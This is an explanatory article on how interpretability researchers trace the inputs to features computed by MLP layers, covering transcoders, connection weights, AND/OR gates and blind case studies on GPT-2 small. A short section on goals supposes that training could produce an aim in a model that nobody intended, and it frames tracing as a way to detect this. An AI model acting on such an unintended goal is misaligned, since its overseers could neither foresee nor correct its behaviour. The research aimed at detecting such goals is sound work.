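# Tracing how MLP layers build abstract concepts from word-level features in language models

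## What it means for a layer to compute a new feature

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Mechanistic interpretability studies how the numbers inside the network turn the text it receives into a prediction. Much of this computation happens in the multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which hold roughly two thirds of the parameters of a standard model. These layers take in signals about particular words ("Michael" came just before "Jordan") and output signals about people, facts and ideas (this person plays basketball). Tracing which earlier signals produced a later one requires some vocabulary.

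### Tokens, the residual stream and the MLP

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to each vector, so a token's vector is its initial vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the work of one layer as two additions, the first from attention and the second from the MLP.

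Attention moves information between tokens. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) uses the idealised example of the text "Michael Jordan plays". At the start, the vector for "Jordan" depends only on that token, so it holds no information about the first name. One of several attention heads then copies the "Michael" signal into the "Jordan" position. An MLP works on each token's vector separately, so it can combine the two names only after this copying.

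What the MLP adds to the residual stream is, leaving out some constants called biases:

output = W_out · activation(W_in · x)

Here x is the token's vector, and W_in and W_out are matrices of learned weights. The activation function acts on each number separately. The simplest one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged; many models use a smoother function called GELU. A neuron is one row of W_in together with the matching column of W_out. The layer takes the dot product of the row with x, applies the activation function, and adds the column, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. The layer can compute more than weighted sums of what was already in x only because of the activation function. Without it, the two matrices would multiply out into a single matrix.

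### Features, and what a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A feature is a direction in the space of these vectors, or sometimes a single neuron, that responds to one recognisable property of the text. The field has no agreed definition, but this one is close to common usage. Beckmann compares a direction to a slider that the layers push up or down as a token passes through the model. The slider's position shows how strongly the property is present. A good feature responds to the same property across many wordings. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the bridge's name, to "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in other languages and to photographs.

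Most neurons do not correspond to a single feature. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined a neuron in the smallest of the Pythia models, a family of openly available research models. It fires on "factors" when the previous word is "prime", on a fragment of the phrase "International Covenant", and on many other unrelated sequences. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles, so each neuron takes part in several features. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise when a model has enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so finding them does not prove superposition.

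Sparse autoencoders are the standard tool for pulling the features apart again. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that takes in a model's vector h and rebuilds it as

h ≈ D · z

where D is a large dictionary of directions and z says how much of each direction to use. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many directions at once, so on any one token only a few entries of z differ from zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which an entry is active and give it a label. The method has recovered millions of features from a single model, many of them far easier to label than neurons. The dictionary is not unique, though. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train a sparse autoencoder again from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features come out the same.

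A more basic limitation here is that a sparse autoencoder only lists the features present in the vector at one point in the network. Suppose a researcher trains one on the vectors that enter an MLP and another on the vectors that leave it. Even if both lists are readable, they don't show how the thousands of neurons in between, each with its own cutoff, produce the second from the first. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher removes an earlier feature for Polish surnames on one text, and a later feature becomes inactive. This shows that the earlier feature mattered to the later one on that text, but not whether a feature for English surnames would have activated the later feature just as well, or whether there are texts where the Polish feature is active and the later one isn't. Running the experiment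 on more texts only gives an average.

One way around this is to train a sparse network to predict the MLP's output from its input. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposed the idea as an early experiment, and Dunefsky and colleagues developed it into a method called transcoders.

### From words to meanings

Features differ in how closely they depend on wording. A lexical feature responds to particular words or word pieces, often only in a particular context, such as "Jordan" after "Michael". An abstract feature responds to a meaning that many wordings share, such as "plays basketball".

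The first step in building abstract concepts is detokenization, which joins tokens into one unit when they form a single word or phrase. "Social security" is two tokens, though it means something that neither word means alone, and "Harvard" without a space in front of it can be split into "Har" and "vard". Many researchers take detokenization to be a main function of early layers. Gurnee and colleagues looked for it with 21 compound words. For each, they found many neurons that responded to the compound but not to pairs that shared only one of its words. On a wider sample of text, the same neurons also responded to many other things, some more strongly than to the compound. But the summed activity of three neurons that responded to "social security" separated that phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers had observed.

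This works because only one two-token sequence can end at any position, so the neurons can jointly represent a compound without a second compound occurring at the same token. The unrelated sequences that trigger one neuron also mostly don't trigger the other two. It is less certain how general this pattern is. As evidence that it is general, Gurnee and colleagues rely on a combination of large input weights and strongly negative biases, which their idealised account of superposition predicts and which they found mainly in early layers.

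A feature that combines "social" and "security" is still lexical, since it depends on those two words. There is no clear break between such features and more abstract ones. Anthropic listed examples from a small eight-layer model. One feature in the second layer responds to the word "I", but only in prose about sex or romance. In the fourth layer, one responds to "him" in emotionally intense settings, and another responds to causes of death, regardless of the wording. A feature in the sixth layer responds to descriptions of conflicts between people. The researchers had the impression that the most abstract features were in layers four to six and that those in the last layer were simple again, often responding to single tokens. However, they had been looking for features relevant to safety and had made no careful count.

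*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) separates token-level features from concept-level features, which respond to a set of tokens related in meaning. It finds that some token-level features gradually become concept-level ones during training, which is one reason to treat abstraction as a matter of degree. Another is that a feature's label can change even when its activity barely does. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) followed a feature for panic through the first six layers of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The feature's activity in each layer had a correlation of 0.96 or more with its activity in the next, yet the automatic labels changed from "terms related to panic and anxiety" to "instances of the word 'panic'" and back to words for fear or distress. Whether this feature counts as lexical or abstract therefore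 depends a good deal on who or what labeled it.

### An AND gate in one neuron

The smallest example of a new feature needs one neuron and two inputs. It comes from a 2023 study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team of how a model recalls the sports that athletes play. Let *michael* be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let *jordan* be 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise. The neuron computes ReLU(michael + jordan − 1).

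| Name | michael | jordan | michael + jordan − 1 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The last column is a logical AND, since the neuron is active only when both names are right. No weighted sum of the inputs can do this, with or without a constant. Its values for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must add up to the same total as its values for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because both pairs contain the same four names. The two totals are equal before ReLU (1 − 1 and 0 + 0) but differ after it (1 and 0). Counting anything above 1.5 on michael + jordan as Michael Jordan would also work, but that cutoff is itself a nonlinear step, which is what the neuron supplies.

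The same arithmetic reaches a more abstract feature. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball; a Michael Duncan or a Tim Jordan may never have touched a ball. With these inputs, one neuron that fires on both players must also fire on at least one of the mixed-up names. Two neurons can manage it:

plays basketball = ReLU(michael + jordan − 1) + ReLU(tim + duncan − 1)

Each neuron's row of W_in picks out one player, and each neuron's column of W_out points along the same "plays basketball" direction. Beckmann describes the first half of the layer as combining features and the second as recalling a stored association, in which the player is the trigger and the weights hold the fact. He concedes that any matrix multiplication can be described either way, so the distinction may be a matter of interpretation. The athlete study found that real models are messier than this pair of neurons.

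### Computing, amplifying and passing on

A feature that is active after a layer may have come from an earlier layer. In the AND gate, the layer *computes* the feature, because no weighted sum of the vector before the layer gives its value and the activation function produces it. From here on, "newly computed feature" means a feature produced this way. A layer can also *amplify* a feature. Suppose an earlier layer has written a "Michael Jordan" direction into the residual stream. A neuron whose row of W_in reads that direction, and whose column of W_out points the same way, strengthens the signal without producing a new feature. If the layer adds nothing along that direction, the residual stream *passes* the feature *on*.

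A computing neuron and an amplifying one look alike from their outputs, since both fire on Michael Jordan and on none of the other three names. The Google DeepMind team separated them using the non-linear excess, which is the activity on Michael Jordan, minus the activity on each of the two half-matching names, plus the activity on Tim Duncan. The excess is zero for a weighted sum and positive for an AND. For the neuron in the table, it is 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0 before ReLU and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 after it, so the ReLU produced the AND. For the amplifying neuron, the excess is already positive before ReLU.

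A full-sized dictionary has too many features for anyone to check their names by hand, so researchers have tried sorting features by similarity instead. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) compared the direction of each feature after a layer with the directions of features before the layer and in the outputs of its MLP and attention. A close match with only the earlier state suggests that the layer passed the feature on. Matches with both the earlier state and the MLP's output suggest that the MLP processed the feature, and a match with only the MLP's output suggests that the feature is new. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that matched only an MLP's output rose around layer 18 of 26 and then fell, after which most features came from earlier layers.

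Balcells and colleagues compared features by their activity on text instead of their directions. They counted two features as the same if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.95. By that standard, more than half of the features in GPT-2 small appeared or disappeared at each layer. A few of the new features resembled AND gates. For example, a feature for Estonia was active almost only when two earlier features were both active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. This is suggestive but weak evidence of an AND. The measure shows that both inputs are nearly always active when the output is, which an AND requires, but not that the two together are enough to activate it. It is also unclear how much of the Estonia feature is new, since one of its inputs already responded most to Estonian place names.

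Direct evidence now shows that resemblance between features is a poor guide to what an MLP does. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) searched one layer of Pythia-160M for cases where an earlier feature and something in the MLP's output jointly predicted a later feature. They then ablated (removed) the MLP's part and measured the change. In 38,125 cases, the later feature moved by at least two standard deviations. In 88% of those, it closely resembled neither the earlier feature nor the MLP's contribution, so a search for similar features would have missed the connection. In a partial test on the larger Gemma 3 4B, covering only the highest-ranked candidates, the figure was 54%. The gap between the two models leaves the size of the problem uncertain. But the AND gate gives a reason to expect it, because "Michael Jordan"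 need not point in the same direction as "Michael" or "Jordan", and features need to resemble their inputs less when a layer does more computation.

### The question about goals

We therefore have to ask which earlier features a layer computes a new one from, and how we could tell whether the answer is right, both for the text at hand and for texts in general. These questions matter for AI safety in large part because of a third question, whether such an answer could show a goal forming.

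An emergent goal is an aim that training produced in a model without anyone intending it. This can happen because, as Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The Golden Gate Bridge feature formed because it helped to predict text, not because anyone programmed it. An aim could in principle form in the same way, and if it did, a researcher could trace the inputs to the features behind it.

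Evidence that a model has a goal would have to show at least that some feature takes its inputs from the model's own situation and then directs what the model does across many different texts. A feature with an alarming label would not be enough. Anthropic's eight-layer model had a feature that the researchers labelled a violence detector, which is no sign that the model was violent, only that it had learned from its training text to recognise violence. A goal would affect behaviour over many tokens, which Barez and colleagues list among the things that remain hard to trace. Most existing methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of a single token.

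## How the inputs to a feature are calculated

Input times gradient is an obvious way to calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to a feature that is active just after an MLP. It multiplies the earlier feature's strength by a slope, which is how much the later feature would rise per small increase in the earlier one. The method is exact for a weighted sum such as 3a + 2b, where a contributes 3a on every text, but it may not be exact for an MLP, which is not a weighted sum.

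### Why the slope changes from text to text

Let d be the direction of the earlier feature, a its activation, and f the direction of the later feature. For an MLP with ReLU, input times gradient gives

contribution = a · Σₙ (w_in,n · d)(w_out,n · f)

where w_in,n is neuron n's row of W_in, w_out,n is its column of W_out, and the sum covers only the neurons that are active on this text. The inactive ones drop out because ReLU is flat below zero. The dot products never change, but the set of active neurons does, and the answer changes with it. Take the neuron ReLU(michael + jordan − 1). On "Michael Jordan" its slope is 1, so "Michael" gets a contribution of 1. On "Michael Duncan" the neuron is inactive and the slope is zero, so the same signal gets a contribution of zero. A real case, as Dunefsky and colleagues point out, involves a very large number of such switches.

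An early remedy, MLP linearization, uses the gradient at one text as an approximation. A researcher picks a text on which the feature is strongly active, calculates the gradient there, and treats it as the feature's input direction. The dot product of this direction with any earlier feature then estimates how strongly the two features are connected.

Researchers tried the method in early 2024 on models with one or two layers. For one feature, they calculated gradients on 48 texts and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity was 0.70 among the 24 texts with the highest activation, but only 0.11 between those texts and the other 24. The gradient therefore describes fairly well which inputs affect the feature once it is active, but it is a poor guide to what would activate it. The method was also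 misleading in at least one case. It attributed very little to attention for a feature that fires on the "'t" in "doesn't". In one example, however, replacing the attention output with that from a text without the feature changed the activation by more than three times the amount the method had attributed to attention.

### The transcoder

A transcoder avoids the approximation by replacing the MLP with something easier to take apart. For a vector x that enters the MLP, it computes

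z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec · z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The matching row of W_enc is the feature's encoder vector, the direction it reads from, and the matching column of W_dec is its decoder vector, the direction it writes to. The original model's weights stay as they are while the transcoder learns to minimise

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · Σᵢ zᵢ

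The first term is the squared distance between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. The second term penalizes feature activity, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. A high λ gives fewer active features per token and a less accurate copy of the MLP's output.

The transcoder has almost the same structure as the MLP, with two matrices and a ReLU between them. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) arrive at the same equations and ask why the ReLU is a problem in the MLP but acceptable in the transcoder. They answer that the penalty on activity makes the transcoder's hidden units interpretable, so these units are themselves the features. Thousands of cutoffs lie between an earlier feature and a later one in the original layer, but the transcoder has only the cutoff of the feature that the researcher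 wants to explain, and everything before it is a weighted sum.

### Activation times connection weight

Let e be the encoder vector of the later feature and b its bias. Before the ReLU, its value is

h = e · x + b

The vector x comes from the residual stream, so it is a sum of everything the earlier layers have added. If transcoders stand in for the earlier MLPs, a large part of that sum consists of decoder vectors, each scaled by its feature's activation. The dot product with e distributes over the sum:

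h = Σᵢ zᵢ · (dᵢ · e) + (token embedding, attention and constants) + b

Here dᵢ is the decoder vector of earlier feature i, and zᵢ · (dᵢ · e) is that feature's input attribution. The activation zᵢ depends on the text, but the dot product dᵢ · e, called the connection weight, is the same for every text because it depends only on the transcoders' learned weights.

For example, suppose a later feature responds to Michael Jordan, and two earlier features, "Michael" and "Jordan", are both active at the "Jordan" token because attention has copied the first name there. "Michael" has activation 2.0 and connection weight 0.6, so it contributes 1.2. "Jordan" has activation 1.5 and connection weight 0.5, so it contributes 0.75. On a text where "Michael" is only half as active, its contribution falls to 0.6, but its connection weight is still 0.6.

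Ablation left open whether, in the Polish surnames example, a feature for English surnames would have activated the later feature just as well. A researcher can now partly answer this by comparing the two connection weights, without running any text. Ge and colleagues similarly conclude that if the main contributor to a feature is active again on another text, the feature will probably be active too, unless new features with negative connection weights are also active.

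However, a large connection weight can arise by chance between features that never affect each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers. It reports that many of the largest connection weights of a feature for saying the name of a game were with features that had no clear relation to games. Millions of features share the residual stream, so some pairs overlap even though they are never active on the same text. Such a pair has a connection weight but no attribution, because at least one of the two features is always inactive.

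### Signals that arrive through attention

The first name in "Michael Jordan" starts at a different token, so a full account has to follow it through the attention head that moves it. What a head adds at token t is

Σₛ pₛₜ · W_OV · xₛ

where xₛ is the vector at an earlier token s, pₛₜ is the share of its attention that the head gives to that token, and W_OV is a matrix of learned weights. The shares depend on the text in a complicated way. Once the researcher records them and treats them as constants, though, the head is a weighted sum too. The attribution of feature i at token s, through this head, becomes

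zᵢ · pₛₜ · (e · W_OV · dᵢ)

Suppose the "Michael" feature has activation 2.0 at its own token, the head gives that token a share of 0.8, and the last factor is 0.75. The contribution is again 2.0 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.2. If the head gave "Michael" a share of only 0.2, the contribution would be 0.3. The activation and the share now both depend on the text, and only the last factor comes from the weights.

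A signal can reach a later feature directly along the residual stream and through several heads at once, so Ameisen and colleagues add up all these routes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which uses gradients instead of multiplying out each route. It blocks the gradients from passing through the attention shares, the normalisation and the transcoder features. Only weighted sums remain, so the gradient no longer depends on where it is measured. One backward pass, the procedure that calculates gradients during training, then gives the attributions of all earlier features to one later feature.

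### Scores for the whole vocabulary

The same dot product works on raw tokens. Each token in the vocabulary enters the model as a vector called its embedding. The dot product of each embedding with a feature's encoder vector gives one score per token, and researchers call the list of scores a de-embedding. Dunefsky and colleagues use it to see which word pieces contribute directly to a feature, such as one for Polish surnames. Putting a head's W_OV matrix between the two vectors gives a list of the tokens that would contribute most if that head attended to them.

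Together, the two lists can show how a feature combines a word with its context. For example, one feature in a one-layer model fires mainly on "is" in writing about religion and politics. Researchers studied it before transcoders were available, so they used the gradient in place of an encoder vector. Forms of the verb "to be" scored highest as the current token. Words such as "mythology", "soul" and "Divine" scored highest through a single attention head, which supplied most of the subject matter.

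De-embeddings can also reveal triggers that a label misses. Another feature in the same model seemed to respond only to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, as in program code. But its de-embedding also had a high score for a letter of the Hindi alphabet. When the researchers put that letter into a text, the feature responded, though more weakly.

The embeddings account for less of the input to features in later layers. When the researchers ranked tokens by their direct path to a feature in the second layer of the two-layer model, the top ten made no sense to them, and the token they expected, an apostrophe, came 159th out of more than 48,000.

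### Freezing the normalisation

In the one remaining nonlinear step, the model normalises each vector before it enters an MLP, mainly by dividing the vector by a measure of its size. Every feature present affects that size, and so slightly changes the effect of every other feature. The standard solution is to measure the divisor on the text being analysed and treat it as a constant.

All attributions that arrive along the residual stream at one token then shrink or grow by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. Comparisons between texts are less reliable because the model does not divide the later feature's bias. The same inputs can therefore activate the feature on one text but not on another where the divisor is larger. The connection weight is "the same for every text" only if we ignore this scaling factor.

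Early experiments with linearization give mixed evidence on whether freezing the divisor does harm. The researchers compared attributions with the effect of removing each component. For the feature that fires on "is" in religious and political writing, freezing improved the match on a broad sample of texts. For a feature that fires on "it is", freezing made the attributions stop matching at all. These models were very small, and single tokens made up a large part of each vector, so the problem may be milder in larger models.

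### The same attributions for AND and OR

So far the bias b has played no part in the attributions. It decides what kind of combination the feature computes. Take the contributions of 1.2 from "Michael" and 0.75 from "Jordan", assume that nothing else contributes, and try two different biases:

| Active inputs | Sum of attributions | Activation with bias −1.5 | Activation with bias −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
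| Michael and Jordan | 1.95 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Michael only | 1.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Jordan only | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a bias of −1.5, the feature is an AND because it needs both names to activate. With a bias of −0.5, either name is enough, so it is an OR. The attributions on the text "Michael Jordan" are 1.2 and 0.75 in both cases, so they can't by themselves be used to tell which of the two the feature computes. The non-linear excess from the athlete study doesn't separate them either, since it is 0.45 for the AND and 0.5 for the OR. They can be separated by testing each name alone, which activates only the OR. The distinction affects what we call the feature, because the AND picks out a person, while the OR picks out anyone called Michael or Jordan.

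Anyone with the transcoder can look up the bias and fill in such a table, which takes a minute for two inputs. But Ameisen and colleagues report around a hundred active features per token, and a table of every combination of a hundred inputs would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows. Many recent transcoders also use a rule called Top-k, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features at each token. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), which applies the method to image models, notes that the derivation then holds only given the features that were kept. Whether a feature is kept depends on the strength of the competing features, which are not in its list of inputs.

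Experiments can recover part of the missing information. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of testing an input. One starts from a text on which all inputs are active and removes one input. The other starts from an altered text on which they are inactive and restores one. In an ideal AND, removing either input switches the output off, but restoring only one does nothing. In an ideal OR, removing one input does nothing, but restoring one is enough to switch the output on. If the output is a plain sum, both tests change it. Running both tests therefore separates the three cases, as long as they use comparable standards for what counts as a change. The standard matters for the OR in the table, where removing "Michael" leaves the feature active but cuts it from 1.45 to 0.25, which would count as a large effect under a strict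 test.

Some OR gates are harder to find. An appendix to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) builds one as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y are 0 or 1. When both inputs are 1, the ReLU outputs zero, and it still outputs zero if either input is removed. Its slope is also zero, and a gradient-based method that the paper tested on a small model with such a gate found neither input. If this ReLU were a transcoder feature, it would be inactive whenever the OR was true, so a list of the active features and their inputs would leave it out.

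### What else the attributions leave out

Suppression is easy to see while the suppressed feature is still active, because the suppressing features have negative attributions. For example, Ge and colleagues found a feature in the output of an early attention layer of GPT-2 small that is active on text inside square brackets. Features for opening brackets increase its activation, and features for closing brackets reduce it. In a text with nested brackets, the main positive input supplied about 103% of the feature's activation inside the inner pair. Just after the inner pair closed, it supplied 314%, so everything else together must have subtracted more than twice the remaining activation.

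Standard attributions explain only active features, so they leave out any feature that has been completely suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem with features for being unable to answer a question, which features for familiar people and facts switch off. Explaining why a model answers confidently requires noticing that the inability features are inactive. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", a method that works when somebody already suspects what to compare.

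Freezing attention hides why a head attends to a particular token. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the attributions show that the earlier "Sally" contributed, but not that the head attended to it because "Aunt" came just before it. Ge and colleagues recover some of this information by splitting the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. In a text that repeats "WebM", the main pairs behind the prediction of the second "M" joined a feature for "Web" at the current token to a feature for "the previous token was Web" at the earlier "M". This takes much more computation than tracing a sum of contributions from single features, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

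Indirect routes matter especially for abstract features. A transcoder feature has the same limit as a single neuron, and "plays basketball" needed one neuron for each player. In Ameisen and colleagues' arithmetic example, no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the separate numbers, so the model needs intermediate features for particular pairs such as 1 + 4. The direct inputs to an abstract feature may therefore be features that already combine names or numbers, and the researcher finds the individual names or numbers only by tracing the inputs to those features. Each further step adds another threshold and another choice of which inputs are too small to follow.

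Tracing is also limited because a transcoder never reproduces its MLP exactly, so part of x belongs to no feature. Researchers represent this remainder as an error term, which can contribute to later features but has no label or inputs of its own. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model that refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malicious software. Almost everything active on the scrambled words was error, so they could not trace the features behind the refusal back to their source.

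### Exact for the transcoder

With attention and normalisation frozen, and the error counted as an input, the contributions and the bias add up exactly to the feature's value before the threshold. This sum describes the transcoder's computation, and it describes the original MLP's only to the extent that the transcoder is faithful, meaning that it computes its output by the same steps. The training loss compares only the outputs, so it doesn't test whether the steps match.

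An attribution can be correct for the transcoder but wrong for the original MLP when inputs nearly always occur together. Suppose a neuron in the MLP fires on "Lumpur" regardless of the word before it. A transcoder feature that reads only the copied signal from "Kuala" would predict the neuron's output almost as well, since each word rarely appears without the other. The attribution would correctly show that "Kuala" activated the transcoder feature, but the MLP neuron doesn't use that word. The error would show up on a text about Kuala Terengganu, another Malaysian city, but such texts may be too rare to affect training much.

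Ameisen and colleagues accept that even a perfect match on the training text would not rule this out. The possibility is worth taking seriously because Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that transcoder features that match no single neuron also fail to match the MLP's Jacobian. The Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For those features, an attribution can be exact for the transcoder and still misdescribe the layer it replaced.

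## Evidence from weights: predicting a feature's triggers without reading the text

Attributions need a check that doesn't depend on the transcoder's own arithmetic. One such check is to predict from the weights what kind of text should activate a feature, and only then read the texts on which the feature is active in the original model. A correct prediction supports the traced path through the earlier layers, but it doesn't show that the feature's own MLP uses the same inputs as its transcoder.

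### The rules of a blind study

Dunefsky and colleagues carried out nine blind case studies on GPT-2 small, in which they tried to work out what triggers a feature without reading the text. They picked the features at random from the transcoder for layer 8, the ninth of twelve because numbering starts at zero. They knew each text only by its index number. They could run the model on it and see which features were active at which position, and with what attributions, but they could not see the tokens. They could also use anything computed from the weights alone, including connection weights and de-embeddings.

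The rules guard against confirmation bias. Someone who has already read the activating texts will tend to look for inputs that fit them, and may overrate the method by ignoring any spurious inputs it also produces. A blind study is also closer to the case that matters for safety, where nobody thought to test the text that triggers a behaviour.

### Feature 355

Feature 355's activation exceeded 11 on 11 of the 12,800 texts. The researchers chose one of these texts, where the feature was active at position 37, and traced its inputs from that position.

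| Position | What the researchers found | Their inference |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | Two layer 0 features with variants of ";" at the top of their de-embeddings | A semicolon |
| 36 | A layer 0 feature for "1973", "1971", "1967" | A year |
| 35 | A layer 6 feature with large connection weights from layer 0 features for pieces of surnames | A surname |
| 31 | A layer 0 feature for "(" | An opening bracket |

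Tracing a second text again turned up a bracket, a year and a semicolon, along with a feature whose de-embedding included "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". The researchers guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons inside academic citations, and then looked at the texts. The strongest examples included the first text they had traced, "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and they found no examples unrelated to the guess.

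The researchers were wrong about one detail, the token at position 35. It must have been the comma after "Poeck", not part of the name, because the trace had also found a feature for "ck" at position 34. The surname feature was therefore active one token after the name ended. The researchers never identified a comma, although many of the strongest examples had one before the year. To test whether it mattered, they compared "(Leisman, 1976;" with "(Leisman 1976;". The activations were 12.5 and 12.1, so the comma made almost no difference. When they replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the comma still had little effect, but both activations fell by more than half, to about 4.9.

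### How the other guesses fared

Most layer 0 features respond to a single token, so a list of the active ones nearly reveals the text. In seven of the nine studies, the researchers therefore did not allow themselves to see which layer 0 features were active. They could still look up the connection weights from layer 0 to later features.

They judged five of the nine guesses successes, two mostly successes and two failures. Both failures were among the seven restricted studies. The successes included a feature for the word "All", one for "said in an interview" and one for "though" or "although" at the start of a clause. These four guesses were wrong or incomplete:

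| Guess | What activates the feature | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| Not offering or providing something, perhaps in legal language | The same, in any kind of text | Mostly a success |
| "Biology" as a subject of study | Sciences in general, such as chemistry, psychology and economics | Failure |
| Phrases like "with a total estimated…" | A looser kind of local context | Failure |

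The "caught" guess was too broad and the "biology" guess too narrow. In both cases the researchers had to judge how broad the category was from a list of words that contribute to the feature. Such a list doesn't show which words are enough to get the feature past its threshold. The "estimated" guess fitted many of the strongest examples but not the weak ones. Most of that feature's input came through attention, where the researchers found the connections harder to interpret.

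The "caught" study also exposed an error in the transcoders. In the original model, the feature activated at 20.0 on "He was caught" and only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced the earlier MLPs, the figures were 16.5 and 9.0. The original layers compute a grammatical distinction that the transcoders largely miss, and a researcher using only the transcoders would have had little reason to suspect this.

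Nine features from one layer are too few to estimate an error rate, and the researchers graded their own guesses. One guess they counted as a success, that a feature was "largely uninterpretable" and sometimes fired on Cyrillic text, was accurate but predicted very little. Still, a guess as specific as "semicolon in a citation" would be very unlikely to be right by luck.

### Later than 1737

Dunefsky and colleagues also applied the method to a behaviour that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had studied neuron by neuron in 2023. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small has to continue with a number above 37, and the MLP in layer 10 is responsible for much of this behaviour. Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and ranked the layer 10 transcoder features by how much their activation varied between prompts.

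One attention head in layer 9 brings the starting year to the last token. The researchers identified the layer 0 features with the largest connection weights to the top-ranked features through this head. Two-digit numbers were among the top tokens in these layer 0 features' de-embeddings, although only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. The three most variable layer 10 features each respond to a range of starting years, raise the probability of later years and lower that of earlier ones. They therefore turn particular number tokens into something closer to "after about this point in the century".

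The researchers then measured how many features the task needs. They kept the *k* most variable features, set the rest to zero, and did the same with neurons. The score was the total probability the model gave to years after the starting year, minus the total it gave to the starting year and earlier years. With fewer than 24 units, transcoder features scored higher than the same number of neurons, and a few features recovered most of the original model's performance.

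The 24th feature made the score drop sharply, possibly because it raises the probability of all years by about the same amount. The score recovers when this feature is left out, but the researchers removed it only after seeing the drop. They had selected it by ranking features by variance, and it varies a lot between prompts without helping to order the years.

### Are transcoder features as readable?

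In 2024 it was also unclear whether transcoder features were harder to interpret than sparse autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features of each kind from layer 15 of Pythia-410M and shuffled them together. A rater then looked at the texts that activated each feature most strongly, without knowing which kind of feature it was.

| | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
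| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but tied to a single token | 6 | 16 |

Chance could easily produce the gap between 41 and 38. It is a less plausible explanation for the gap between 6 and 16, which matters more here because it concerns how lexical the features are. We should also expect this second gap, because the sparse autoencoder was trained to reconstruct the MLP's input, in which the current token is prominent, while the transcoder was trained to predict the MLP's output from that input.

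The researchers also compared accuracy at equal sparsity on three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Transcoders did as well or better on all three, though the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that skip transcoders, which add a direct weighted-sum path from the layer's input to its output, were easier to interpret than sparse autoencoders for the same loss of performance. These comparisons settled the practical question of which tool to use, but they have little bearing on whether a transcoder reaches its output by the same steps as the MLP.

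### An early sign of trouble

Before transcoders, researchers developed MLP linearization and used it to make similar predictions in five case studies of one- and two-layer models. They had read the activating texts first, so the studies weren't blind, but they reported every feature they started on. Their most striking prediction was that a feature for a bracket and quotation mark would also respond to a Hindi letter. For a feature that fires on "it is", the de-embedding indicated "is" as the current token, and one attention head supplied the preceding "It".

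The attributions broadly agreed with causal tests, in which the researchers replaced a component's output with its output on another text. One exception was the "'t" feature, where the attributions missed the role of attention.

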